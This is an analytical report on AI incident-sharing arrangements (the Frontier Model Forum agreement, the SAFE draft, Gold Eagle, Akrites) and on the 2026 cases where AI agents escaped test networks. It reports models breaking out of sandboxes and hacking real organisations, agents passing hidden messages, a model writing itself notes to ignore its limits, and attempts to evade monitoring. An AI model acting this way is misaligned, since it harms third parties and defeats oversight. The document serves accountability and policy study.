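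Antitrust law can also protect the public's access to information. In the 1970s, Indiana dentists agreed to refuse insurers' requests for patients' X-rays. They said insurers might misread the X-rays and deny patients proper care. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court held the agreement illegal because the dentists had jointly withheld information that their customers wanted and that competition might have led some dentists to provide. A confidential pool whose members promised only not to publish one another's reports would be in a much stronger legal position. A pool that forbade its members to tell customers about their own incidents, or expelled those who did, would look more like the dentists' agreement.

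## What the AI companies' sharing arrangements say

US law leaves AI developers fairly free to exchange incident reports in confidence, provided they leave out prices and product plans and do not stop one another from telling customers. How much a developer tells its rivals therefore depends largely on the terms of the arrangement it has joined. The Frontier Model Forum has run an information-sharing pool since 2025 under an unpublished agreement. SAFE's drafters have posted their proposed rules on GitHub, where anyone can read and comment on them, but no company seems to be reporting under them yet.

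### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build channels for sharing safety information, and its member companies signed an agreement 20 months later. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections. In the meantime, the Forum tried out sharing with material that members were publishing anyway. It alerted researchers at the other companies to several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) published by Anthropic and to OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models. Such alerts can speed up repairs, but they don't test whether a company will tell its rivals something it would rather keep private.

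As of May 2026 the signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share three kinds of information.

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Anything that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, corrupted training data |
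| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; model autonomy |

A company that receives shared information may use it only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief: detecting threats, strengthening safeguards, monitoring for misuse, evaluating models, checking its own systems for weaknesses, planning its response to incidents, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, and carrying out the parts of model development that concern safety. A company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may therefore test its own model against them, or use them to generate training examples that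 close a known gap. It may not use them to improve its product in other ways.

These limits address one worry that Gordon and colleagues left out of their model, which is that a firm's information will help its competitors. The limits are hard to enforce, because no member can see how another trains its models, and an engineer who has read about a rival's new capability can't forget it. They also don't protect a firm from lawsuits or lost customers if a report leaks.

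The nine purposes do not include warning a customer, telling a regulator or informing the public. The agreement makes it easier for members to share information with each other but harder to share it with anyone else. It may well contain exceptions, such as for disclosures required by law. But going by the Forum's summary, a member that learned from a rival's report that a third party was in danger would have no clear permission to warn that party.

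### What the Forum claims for its first year

The Forum's page on the scheme, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three public documents: the 2025 announcement, a progress report and the May brief. In the progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, dated February 16, 2026, the Forum wrote that its members had successfully shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said these had supported the companies' efforts to make their models safer.

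Members had also used shared information to write guidance on how models should respond to biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have legitimate or harmful purposes, and to build datasets for testing those responses. This is the most concrete result the Forum reports. Outsiders could examine the guidance if the Forum released it, and the Forum said it hoped to share more about it later in the year. The Forum considers some other material too sensitive to publish, since a working collection of jailbreaks would also help people who want to misuse a model.

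In February the Forum had said only that shared information supported the firms' efforts, but by May it wrote that the information "has led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no example of an improvement, and did not say how many reports members had filed, whether all six had contributed, or whether any report concerned a member's own failure. Outsiders cannot check the claim because neither the agreement nor the reports are public. It may be true, since the companies have security teams that would act on a new jailbreak within days, and six competitors would probably not have kept up an exchange that was useless to them.

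The Forum could publish a good deal about its reports without identifying any member. Auditors of the government's automated system report its participants and volume every two years, which is how they found that one contributor supplied most of the data. If the Forum published the number of reports in each category and the number of members that had filed at least one, readers could see whether its pool had the same weakness. With only six companies, very detailed counts could reveal who had filed, but a yearly total for each category would not. An outside reviewer could also read the reports confidentially and state publicly whether they had led to fixes.

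The Forum plans to try the arrangement with other frontier AI companies. A larger pool would make it harder to guess who wrote an anonymous report, and would bring in developers whose safeguards may need the most help. It would also make leaks more likely. If each recipient had a 2 percent chance of leaking a given report, the chance of a leak would be about 10 percent with six members (five recipients) and about 20 percent with twelve (eleven recipients).

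### Whether an escaped model would count

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills on a closed network. The agent finds a flaw in the server that supplies the network with software, uses it to reach the internet and breaks into another company's database. The developer's monitoring system sends an alert, but nobody reads it for nine days.

The agent's abilities fit the category of capabilities of concern quite well. The Forum's examples include offensive hacking and model autonomy, and the agent has shown both. The developer would still have to judge that these abilities could cause large-scale harm, and it could reasonably decide otherwise if the agent had merely used a connection that someone had left open.

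The rest of the incident fits the Forum's categories less well. The flaw in the server might count as a weakness that compromises the security of a frontier model, but all the Forum's examples in that category involve somebody attacking or tricking the model. The category of threats covers people trying to get at a model, whereas here the model is the intruder. No category clearly covers the unread alarm. A member could therefore share the escape in good faith as a finding about what its model can do, and leave out how its own precautions failed. Its rivals would learn that such models can break out of a test network, but they might not learn to check whether anyone reads their alarms at the weekend.

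Nothing in the Forum's public documents obliges a member to report any of this. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary and says it enables signatories to share. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which he gave to a House subcommittee as the Forum's executive director, also describes it as voluntary. The Forum has announced no list of events that members must report, no deadline and no penalty for failing to report. The agreement's unpublished text could contain such a duty, but it would be odd for the Forum never to mention it.

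The inequality from the five-firm example implies that a voluntary pool is likely to collect mainly reports that would do their authors little harm if leaked. In that example, a report cost its author 1 to write, had a 10 percent chance of leaking, and gave access to reports worth 16. Suppose that a leaked jailbreak costs the author 1, since every developer's model has them, and that a leaked account of its agent attacking a stranger costs it 50. The expected cost of sharing is then 1.1 for the jailbreak and 6 for the attack. If the pool excluded members it caught hiding incidents, it would have to catch about 7 percent of those hiding jailbreaks to make sharing them worthwhile, but 37.5 percent of those hiding attacks. If it caught one in five, members would share jailbreaks but not attacks, and its managers could truthfully report that members were sharing even though the pool received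 no accounts of attacks.

### Whether sharing should trigger a duty to report

The Forum recommends that taking part in a sharing forum not by itself oblige a company to report to the government. Suppose instead that the law required a developer to report to the state anything it described to another developer as a safety problem. An engineer who saw an agent behave strangely in a test would have to consult a lawyer before asking a counterpart elsewhere whether they had seen the same thing. The lawyer's safest advice would be to wait until the company understood the behavior, and by then the other company might have had its own accident. A developer that never joined a forum would avoid the duty, so the law would in effect penalize joining.

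Officials would gain little from the rule, because companies would stop sharing what it was meant to capture. The information officials still received would include thousands of jailbreaks and internet addresses that are not incidents. Congress accepted similar reasoning in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which barred regulators from using shared indicators against a company's lawful activities.

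The main objection is that the more candid the members are with one another, the wider the gap between what they know and what the officials writing the rules know. Suppose one agent at each of the six members escaped a test network in the same year without hurting anyone. California's law would probably not require any of the members to report it. Engineers in the pool would see six cases and conclude that a common containment method was failing, while state officials would see none and might conclude that escapes were rare. INPO's arrangement with the NRC avoided much of this problem because the NRC received INPO's event reports, sat in on its database users' group, and had its own mandatory reports of many near misses.

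Some of this information may reach the US government anyway. Meserole told the subcommittee that many frontier developers have voluntary channels to the government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that tests models. The Forum also says it is exploring how to share information with governments. But companies choose what to send through these channels, as they do with the pool.

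Legal deadlines usually run from the day a company learns of an event, and a message to rivals on June 3 is good evidence that the company knew by then. If lawmakers barred authorities from ever using such messages, a company could tell its rivals in June and tell the regulator that it found out in August. A narrower rule would prevent this by providing that sharing creates no new duty but does not excuse a company from any duty that arises from the event itself. The Forum's recommendation is compatible with this rule, and that seems the better way to read it.

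Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to publish information that a company volunteered. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling, whether the government must publish it depends heavily on whether the agency has promised privacy, so an agency could settle much of the question by saying in advance what it will protect.

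### The duties in the SAFE draft

The SAFE draft would treat the escape in the earlier example differently. According to Axios, members would have to report an AI system that gets into a third party's system without authorization, however capable the agent was. The company would have to report the break-in even if the agent thought it was in a simulation. "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," the drafters wrote, although a mistaken belief may help explain what happened. The rule suits AI agents because even the people who trained them find their intentions hard to establish.

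Members would also report certain near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said he expects these to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. He added that the usual channels for reporting software flaws do not suit such cases. A software flaw gets an identifying number and eventually a patch, but an agent's bad behavior may not recur when the same test runs again, and there may be nothing to patch.

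The draft is narrower than the federal agencies' October guidance in one respect. Its main reporting triggers all concern other people's systems or confidential information, so they would not cover an agent that switched off its own monitoring on a closed network. That incident would be reportable only if it fell within the drafters' list of near misses. The trigger for continued probing of a live target depends on the operator suspecting that the activity is unauthorized, so a company that watches its agents closely would acquire duties that a careless company would not.

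If a member discovered a break-in on a Monday morning and the deadlines ran from then, it would tell the affected company as soon as possible, and by Thursday it would tell any customers whose data may be exposed. It would send the exchange a confidential report by the end of Friday. It would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

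These stages partly address the Forum's complaint that short deadlines for mandatory reporting often assume a company has already found the root cause, and so produce unreliable reports or unreasonable burdens. Under the SAFE draft, a company would need to give only a first account in the first week. The 90-day update would also give the exchange some way of following up, which the Forum's scheme does not appear to have. However, the company would still be describing its own repairs, whereas INPO sends people to look.

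Members would preserve for later analysis the prompts, a record of each step the agent took, its calls to other software, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. In the example, these records would show how the agent reached the internet and perhaps when the alarm went off. The reviews the Linux Foundation describes would cover monitoring and human operations as well as the model and its safeguards. They would therefore include the unread alarm, which has no clear place in the Forum's categories.

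Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the scheme follows NASA's aviation reporting system and compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison mixes two systems, because flight recorders go to accident investigators, who publish their findings, rather than to NASA. SAFE would combine NASA's confidentiality with the kind of evidence investigators use, and no single body in US aviation has to reconcile the two in that form.

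Companies that keep such records could regret it, because the draft offers no safe harbor. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish concludes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records kept for the industry's benefit, and expects companies to act accordingly. After a serious break-in, the added legal risk is real but probably smaller than it looks, because a US company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant evidence whether or not it belongs to an exchange. The extra exposure comes mostly from near misses and minor incidents that nobody has yet thought of suing over, which are the events that SAFE most needs.

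When the draft came out, before any member had a report to file, Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security teams are used to exchanging information about attackers, but the audits of the sector centers suggest that they less readily share accounts of their own mistakes.

### Who would run SAFE and who would join

Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, among others, wrote the draft. Several of these companies sell security products or services that pooled knowledge about AI failures could improve, as Symantec did in Gal-Or and Ghose's example, so they have a commercial reason to contribute and to want others to contribute. Hugging Face had been a victim a few weeks earlier, and victims benefit from a rule that makes developers report incidents.

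None of this makes the draft unsound, but it explains why the draft stresses neutrality. It proposes independent governance so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. In September 2026 the Linux Foundation took over the alliance from Nvidia, its founder, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. Nvidia still has a large interest in the outcome because it has agreed to buy Hugging Face and supplies chips to most of the developers whose incidents the exchange would analyze.

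Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, objects that the draft builds the scheme around the participating organizations. He writes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that he once clipped a corner of restricted airspace and reported himself to NASA because it is a public body that cannot punish pilots and has no commercial interest in their mistakes. SAFE would have no such body, since governments would only observe. He wants international public bodies to help define what counts as an incident and to distribute the lessons. He compares SAFE with the internet's naming system, for which the US government chose a private manager in the late 1990s and settled the question of international legitimacy only in 2016.

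Accascina's more practical criticism concerns who decides what the public may know. The draft allows the exchange to publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings when it is safe to do so, and he asks for whom it has to be safe. Embarrassment to the company that failed could be treated as a risk to the public. He proposes keeping individual reports confidential but making the lessons public by default, with narrow, reviewable exceptions that expire. The company concerned could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but would not make the final decision. This would also help developers outside the exchange avoid mistakes its members already understood.

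A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it, but nobody outside an AI company can see what its agents are doing. He also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get. Accascina conceded the point and answered that SAFE would at least give the industry a common record, which it now lacks. Flores's first objection is harder to answer, because firms in the five-firm example report only if unreported incidents are likely enough to be discovered, and SAFE would rely mainly on victims to discover them. It would have almost no way to learn of a near miss that a member chose not to report.

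Even public lessons would not let customers tell a careful company from a careless one. Basu's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes from an email by Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database. He argues that without government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one caused. That risk gives a careful developer a reason to want public figures for each company. SAFE's 30-day reports could supply some of them if members rarely used the exceptions.

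So far, the companies with the most to report have not joined the alliance. In October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that its more than 100 members included Microsoft but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Those four have signed the Forum's agreement. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said hundreds more companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, and acknowledged that some would always ask whether sharing was good for their own business. A hundred firms that use AI agents could contribute useful reports on how agents fail in ordinary offices, but only a handful of developers test the most capable models before release, and the agents escaped during those tests.

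The Open Secure AI Alliance's members do not appear to have adopted SAFE or begun to collect reports. In early September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed the draft as a current request for comments. On December 1, the members released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding and reducing risks in AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Such tools are easier for the alliance to produce than an incident exchange, because a company can contribute a test without admitting anything about itself.

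### Model copying

Rival AI companies share information more readily when an outsider causes the problem. One such problem is what developers call adversarial distillation, in which a company sends another company's model huge numbers of questions, against the owner's terms of service, and trains its own model on the answers. Meserole told the subcommittee that the copy gains much of the original's ability but none of its safeguards. If its maker then releases it openly, anyone can use it for hacking.

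According to press reports, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share information that would help them detect such copying. This sharing fits the agreement's category of threats because it concerns outsiders misusing access to a model. Each company benefits when the others spot the same accounts or the same pattern of questions.

The reported exchange about distillation is weak evidence that the companies would share their own failures. A company whose model has been copied loses little by disclosing it first, and may even benefit, because being worth copying is flattering. Meserole's testimony cites public complaints about distillation that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each made in February 2026, two months before the reported exchange. Pooling the information could speed up detection, but it did not reveal anything the companies had been hiding. They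 also had a strong commercial motive to share, since the copies compete with their products.

That motive makes antitrust law relevant. If three leading developers exchange lists of suspicious customers and then all cut off the same ones, the result could look like a joint refusal to deal with a competitor. Meserole said clearer guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

### Gold Eagle and Akrites

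AI models now find security flaws in software faster than people can repair them. President Trump ordered a federal clearinghouse in June 2026, and the White House launched the group behind it in July, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that the group included developers of open-source models but did not name the companies. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the Treasury, the Defense Department and the agency CISA manage the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, and companies take part voluntarily.

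If a developer's model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the developer can report it to Gold Eagle. Officials check that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it, which matters when several companies' models are scanning the same code. The program's maker learns of the flaw through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs for CISA. Gold Eagle also ranks the flaws so that operators of hospitals or power grids know which repairs to make first.

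The 2015 Act may protect companies that take part, at least until its current extension expires on December 11, 2026. They could also rely on contract terms. Mondaq's analysis recommends that they ask a lawyer which protections apply.

Gold Eagle does not take reports of incidents, which companies are supposed to send through existing channels. In the escaped agent example, the flaw in the software server would belong in Gold Eagle, but the escape would not. Officials could receive an accurate description of the flaw, and the server's maker could fix it, without either learning that an agent had used it to attack someone. Such a report does the developer almost no harm, since the mistake was another company's, and it may even advertise its model's skill.

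The leading developers have also joined a private scheme for such flaws. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort to repair and disclose weaknesses in important open-source software through a shared response team. Its participants include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of these four have not joined the alliance behind SAFE, although the Linux Foundation now hosts both. They may have had more time to consider Akrites, or may prefer the Forum for anything about their own models. But the contrast is consistent with the economic models, since developers report faults in other people's software under Akrites and would report their own under SAFE.

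### The proposed AI center

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended an information sharing and analysis center for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would share information about threats to AI security across sectors the government treats as critical, such as energy and finance. The center does not appear to have opened. Mondaq's overview of the federal, state and private programs available to companies after August 2026 mentions no such center, and *AI Security Priorities* was still arguing for one that year.

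Meserole argued in June against building new channels. He told the subcommittee that strengthening existing ones would be faster and more effective because people already trust them, and he named the sector centers, the developers' channels to the government and the Forum's agreement. The Forum has an interest in that advice, since a federal center could duplicate or replace its own channel. The advice is reasonable for warnings about hackers, which the sector centers already handle. It is less useful for incidents caused by a company's own agents, because none of the channels he named was built to collect reports of them.

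### The arrangements compared

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* sorts reporting systems by features such as who sends and receives reports, whether anyone enforces reporting, and what happens after a report arrives. The table compares the AI arrangements, as they stood in late 2026, on similar features.

| Arrangement | Members | Content | Duty to report | Checks | What is published |
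|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Flaws in models, threats to them, dangerous capabilities | None; sharing is voluntary | None that outsiders can see | General progress statements |
| Exchange on model copying, through the Forum | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to press reports | Signs that outsiders are copying a model | None known | None known | Nothing from the exchange itself |
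| SAFE (draft) | None yet; Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are outside the alliance that proposed it | Unauthorized access by AI systems, breaches of confidential data, certain near misses | For members, a confidential report within four business days; no legal force | Preserved records, review by the exchange, 90-day update on repairs | A factual report within 30 days, with exceptions; shared guidance |
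| Gold Eagle | Federal agencies, AI developers and infrastructure operators; no public list of developers | Software flaws that AI finds | None; voluntary | Officials confirm each flaw and remove duplicates | Flaws, through coordinated disclosure |
| Akrites | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology and financial companies | Flaws in open-source software | None known | A shared response team handles flaws | Flaws, through coordinated disclosure |
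| AI information sharing center (proposed) | Critical infrastructure sectors | Threats to AI security | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

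## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement was already in force when AI agents began breaking into the systems of organizations unconnected to the agents' developers. By August 2026, four of the agreement's six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had each had at least one such incident. They shared a problem and had a private channel for discussing it, and the dates show fairly well how most of them found out about the problem.

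### Who knew, and when

Most of the break-ins happened in capture-the-flag tests, which measure a model's hacking skill by telling it to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to see what the model can do without them. All four companies used test networks from Irregular, a startup with offices in Israel and the United States. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular had in effect left its networks open to the internet. In one scenario, it had also given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each attacked a real organization because of this kind of coincidence. It may have been the same organization, although nobody has said so.

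The Hugging Face breach began on OpenAI's systems, where agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found a way to leave one another messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16. The company had told law enforcement and knew that the attacker was an AI system but not whose it was. OpenAI identified itself five days later.

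Journalists revealed the incidents at Meta and Google. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, published in The Information on August 5, reported the first, citing people familiar with the matter. Meta confirmed it later that day, according to The News. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google said nothing publicly about its three break-ins until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google had told the three companies, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, and had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

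| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Whom it told privately | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20, though staff saw early signs in late May | Hugging Face, by July 21; EU authorities | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (whose agents) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models at three organizations | April at the earliest | July 23 to 24 | Irregular and the victims, July 27 | July 30 | Anthropic |
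| Anthropic's model, a fourth incident | January | August | The victims, date unknown | September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's model in an Irregular test | Unknown | July 29, from Irregular | Unknown | August 4 | OpenAI |
| Meta's model at one company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 5 | The Information, then Meta |
| Google's model at three companies | May | End of July, from Irregular | The victims and authorities, dates unknown | September 18 | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |
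| OpenAI's agent at an Australian health statistics portal | June | August | The Australian government, September 10 | Late September | OpenAI |

In the cases with known dates, the companies usually took longer to notice a break-in than to disclose it. Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to notice the earliest case from that summer's review and one week to announce it. Google learned of its incidents about two months or more after they happened and disclosed them publicly seven weeks later. OpenAI found the Australian breach one to three months after it happened and took at least ten more days to tell the government. Confidentiality could make a company more willing to report an incident it knows about, but much of the delay came before the companies knew.

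The list is incomplete. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language, in May, and that OpenAI disclosed this only after the Hugging Face breach. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes researchers who found 18,000 posts on a German message board from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but the researchers made the discovery themselves.

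### How the lesson spread

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI identified itself, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had gone through 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins, which it had missed for about three months. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything either.

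OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw, while Anthropic's models had found the internet connection open. Anthropic therefore needed to know only that a test network could reach the internet when nobody expected it to, not the technical details of what had gone wrong at OpenAI. OpenAI's first announcement was enough for that, although Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, found that other people in the industry were unsatisfied with it.

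Anthropic told Irregular about its discovery on July 27. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular warned OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during tests, and it alerted Google at about the same time. The order suggests that Anthropic's discovery led Irregular to check its other clients' tests, though Irregular was also investigating and may have found some cases independently.

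Irregular in effect acted as a confidential pool. It saw the same fault at several competitors and warned at least two of them privately. By August 7 it had cut off internet access for all the models it tested, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Semafor. This protected every client without any developer having to disclose its incident to another. Irregular also kept its clients' incidents confidential, refusing on August 7 to name other affected developers (Mercer, 2026, *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*). The public did not hear about Google for another six weeks.

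It is less clear how Meta found out. The Center for AI Safety places Meta's discovery after Anthropic's. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved exactly the fault Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Two days after Meta's statement, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to ask the company when it had first detected the activity and when it had told the victim, so the statement evidently left out those dates.

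There is no public evidence that a warning about any of these incidents passed through the Frontier Model Forum, though its members may have exchanged warnings privately. But Anthropic credits OpenAI's public announcement with prompting its review, and OpenAI and Google learned of their own cases at Irregular from Irregular. If a member had shared an early warning about test networks through the Forum, it is odd that three other members were still running tests with the same fault.

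OpenAI had seen enough to send a warning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using the unauthorized message board and had reached the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several similar missed signs. OpenAI did report one flaw by July 8, in software made by another company, JFrog. As with Akrites and Gold Eagle, reporting another company's mistake was easier than reporting one's own.

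If OpenAI had warned its rivals on June 1, and Anthropic had reacted as fast as it did in July, Anthropic would have found its own break-ins by June 4, 50 days sooner than it did. Other developers using Irregular might also have stopped their tests then. The warning would still have come too late for the April and May cases. The main obstacle to such a warning seems to have been inside OpenAI, where the people who saw the signs and the people who could have acted on them understood the situation differently, much as at Babcock & Wilcox in 1978.

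OpenAI did not immediately suspect itself when Hugging Face announced the attack. Willison (2026) describes the sequence of events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On July 16 OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 20 it contacted Hugging Face again because its own investigation had found Hugging Face credentials that needed canceling. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI then realized that its agents were the attackers. Both companies had investigated separately before this exchange identified the source.

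Not every tester cut off internet access after OpenAI's well-publicized announcement. Four days later, on July 25, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, began a test with internet access switched on, accepting the risk so that agents could work as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They identified 19 events in which agents had gone out of bounds, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's.

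Preparing for an outside investigation led Anthropic to its fourth incident, a break-in from January. Anthropic had first searched its records after OpenAI's announcement, but that search missed a set that included the break-in. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

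### SAFE's deadlines applied to two cases

The SAFE draft sets deadlines of four business days for the confidential report and 30 days for the public one. These deadlines bound no company in the summer of 2026, but they can be used to compare two companies that had the same fault at the same contractor. The table assumes that the deadlines run from discovery and that Irregular alerted Google on July 31, the latest date consistent with the reports and the one most favorable to Google.

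| | Anthropic, three organizations | Google, three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | July 24 | July 31 |
| Confidential report due | July 30 | August 6 |
| Public report due | August 23 | August 30 |
| Public learned | July 30 | September 18 |
| Difference from the public deadline | 24 days early | 19 days late |

Anthropic went public on the day its confidential report would have been due, so the exchange would have gained at most some technical detail. Google's report would have reached the exchange 43 days before the public heard, but only a day after Meta's case came out. By then three developers had described the same fault, and Irregular was closing the connection. The other members would mainly have learned that Google had the problem too.

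The deadline for public reports would have made more difference. Google's reason for not disclosing the hacks was that they had caused no harm. It compared them to a bug bounty program, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays them for finding any, but nobody had invited Google's model to do this. The SAFE draft makes no exception for incidents that cause no harm, though a lenient exchange might have agreed that a report wasn't appropriate.

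Google's silence also made it harder to check its reassurance. The company said its model had stopped each time it recognized that a system was real, and a spokesperson said it had acted appropriately. In July, Anthropic had been similarly reassured by an experimental model that stopped on its own. It later re-ran that model from earlier points in the test and found that it usually kept attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also withdrew its initial view that the incidents were mainly operational failures, and concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. If Google has done similar tests, it has not announced the results.

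Neither deadline would have shortened the months before the companies knew about the incidents. A scheme whose deadline ran from discovery could even reward a company for looking less carefully, unless it also required members to search their records when another member reported a break-in. Anthropic's review suggests that such a search can be quick, but the company's fourth case showed that it can also miss incidents.

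### Counting the incidents

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which an agent took harmful actions that its operator did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger held 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 when Manifold counted them on October 30. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. About 14 of the 59 disclosures fully explained the root cause, and about seven gave the exact model and version.

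The count comes from a vendor, which benefits if companies worry about rogue agents. It also covers only incidents that became public. An incident from September could enter the ledger by October 30 only if somebody disclosed it within 60 days, so slower disclosures from that month are still missing and the true median is probably longer. But the 70 days include the time before the company knew. Anthropic's earliest case from April took at least 91 days by this measure, seven of them after the discovery.

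Three-quarters of the public accounts did not fully explain the root cause, which a rival's engineers need, and this supports one argument for confidential pools. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that security professionals are used to information sharing that AI still lacks. But developers have published a great deal when pressed. OpenAI followed its July announcement with a conference talk on August 5 and a full technical report on August 26, and Anthropic released the record of its most troubling test run.

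Many more episodes never reach the public. Axios reported in late September, according to Free Press Journal, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an independent evaluator would consider problematic. The cases came from both internal tests and ordinary use, and included escapes from test environments and attempts to avoid monitoring. Most are not known to have caused real harm, and the total could grow.

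Such numbers are possible because developers run so many tests. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of test runs where it could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, although ordinary tests should produce far fewer. The 59 cases in Manifold's ledger and the tens of thousands under review are counts of different things, so their ratio does not show how much companies are hiding, but it does show how much a pool would have to sort through. If only 1 percent of 20,000 episodes met SAFE's definitions, the exchange would receive 200 reports, each with records for its analysts to examine.

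### OpenAI's public alternative

On September 16 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and publishing cases of what it calls misalignment, such as models that act without authorization, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. It also published six reports of incidents from training or testing in previous months. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, one describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal limits. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, so that it would have a web page to cite.

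The first case harmed no other company, and people outside OpenAI would probably never have learned of it if OpenAI had kept quiet. Companies can most easily hide this kind of event, and a confidential pool is supposed to encourage them to share it. OpenAI published it instead, arguing that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that people outside the companies can examine. Rivals, officials and researchers all received the report at once, and no exchange had to decide who could read it.

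Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process a step in the right direction but pointed out that it remains internal and voluntary. OpenAI decides what to investigate and what to publish, so readers cannot tell whether the six reports are typical. The reported incidents were also fairly mild compared with the Hugging Face breach. A company could publish many small oddities and still withhold its worst failure. An outside auditor with access to the full list could check for this.

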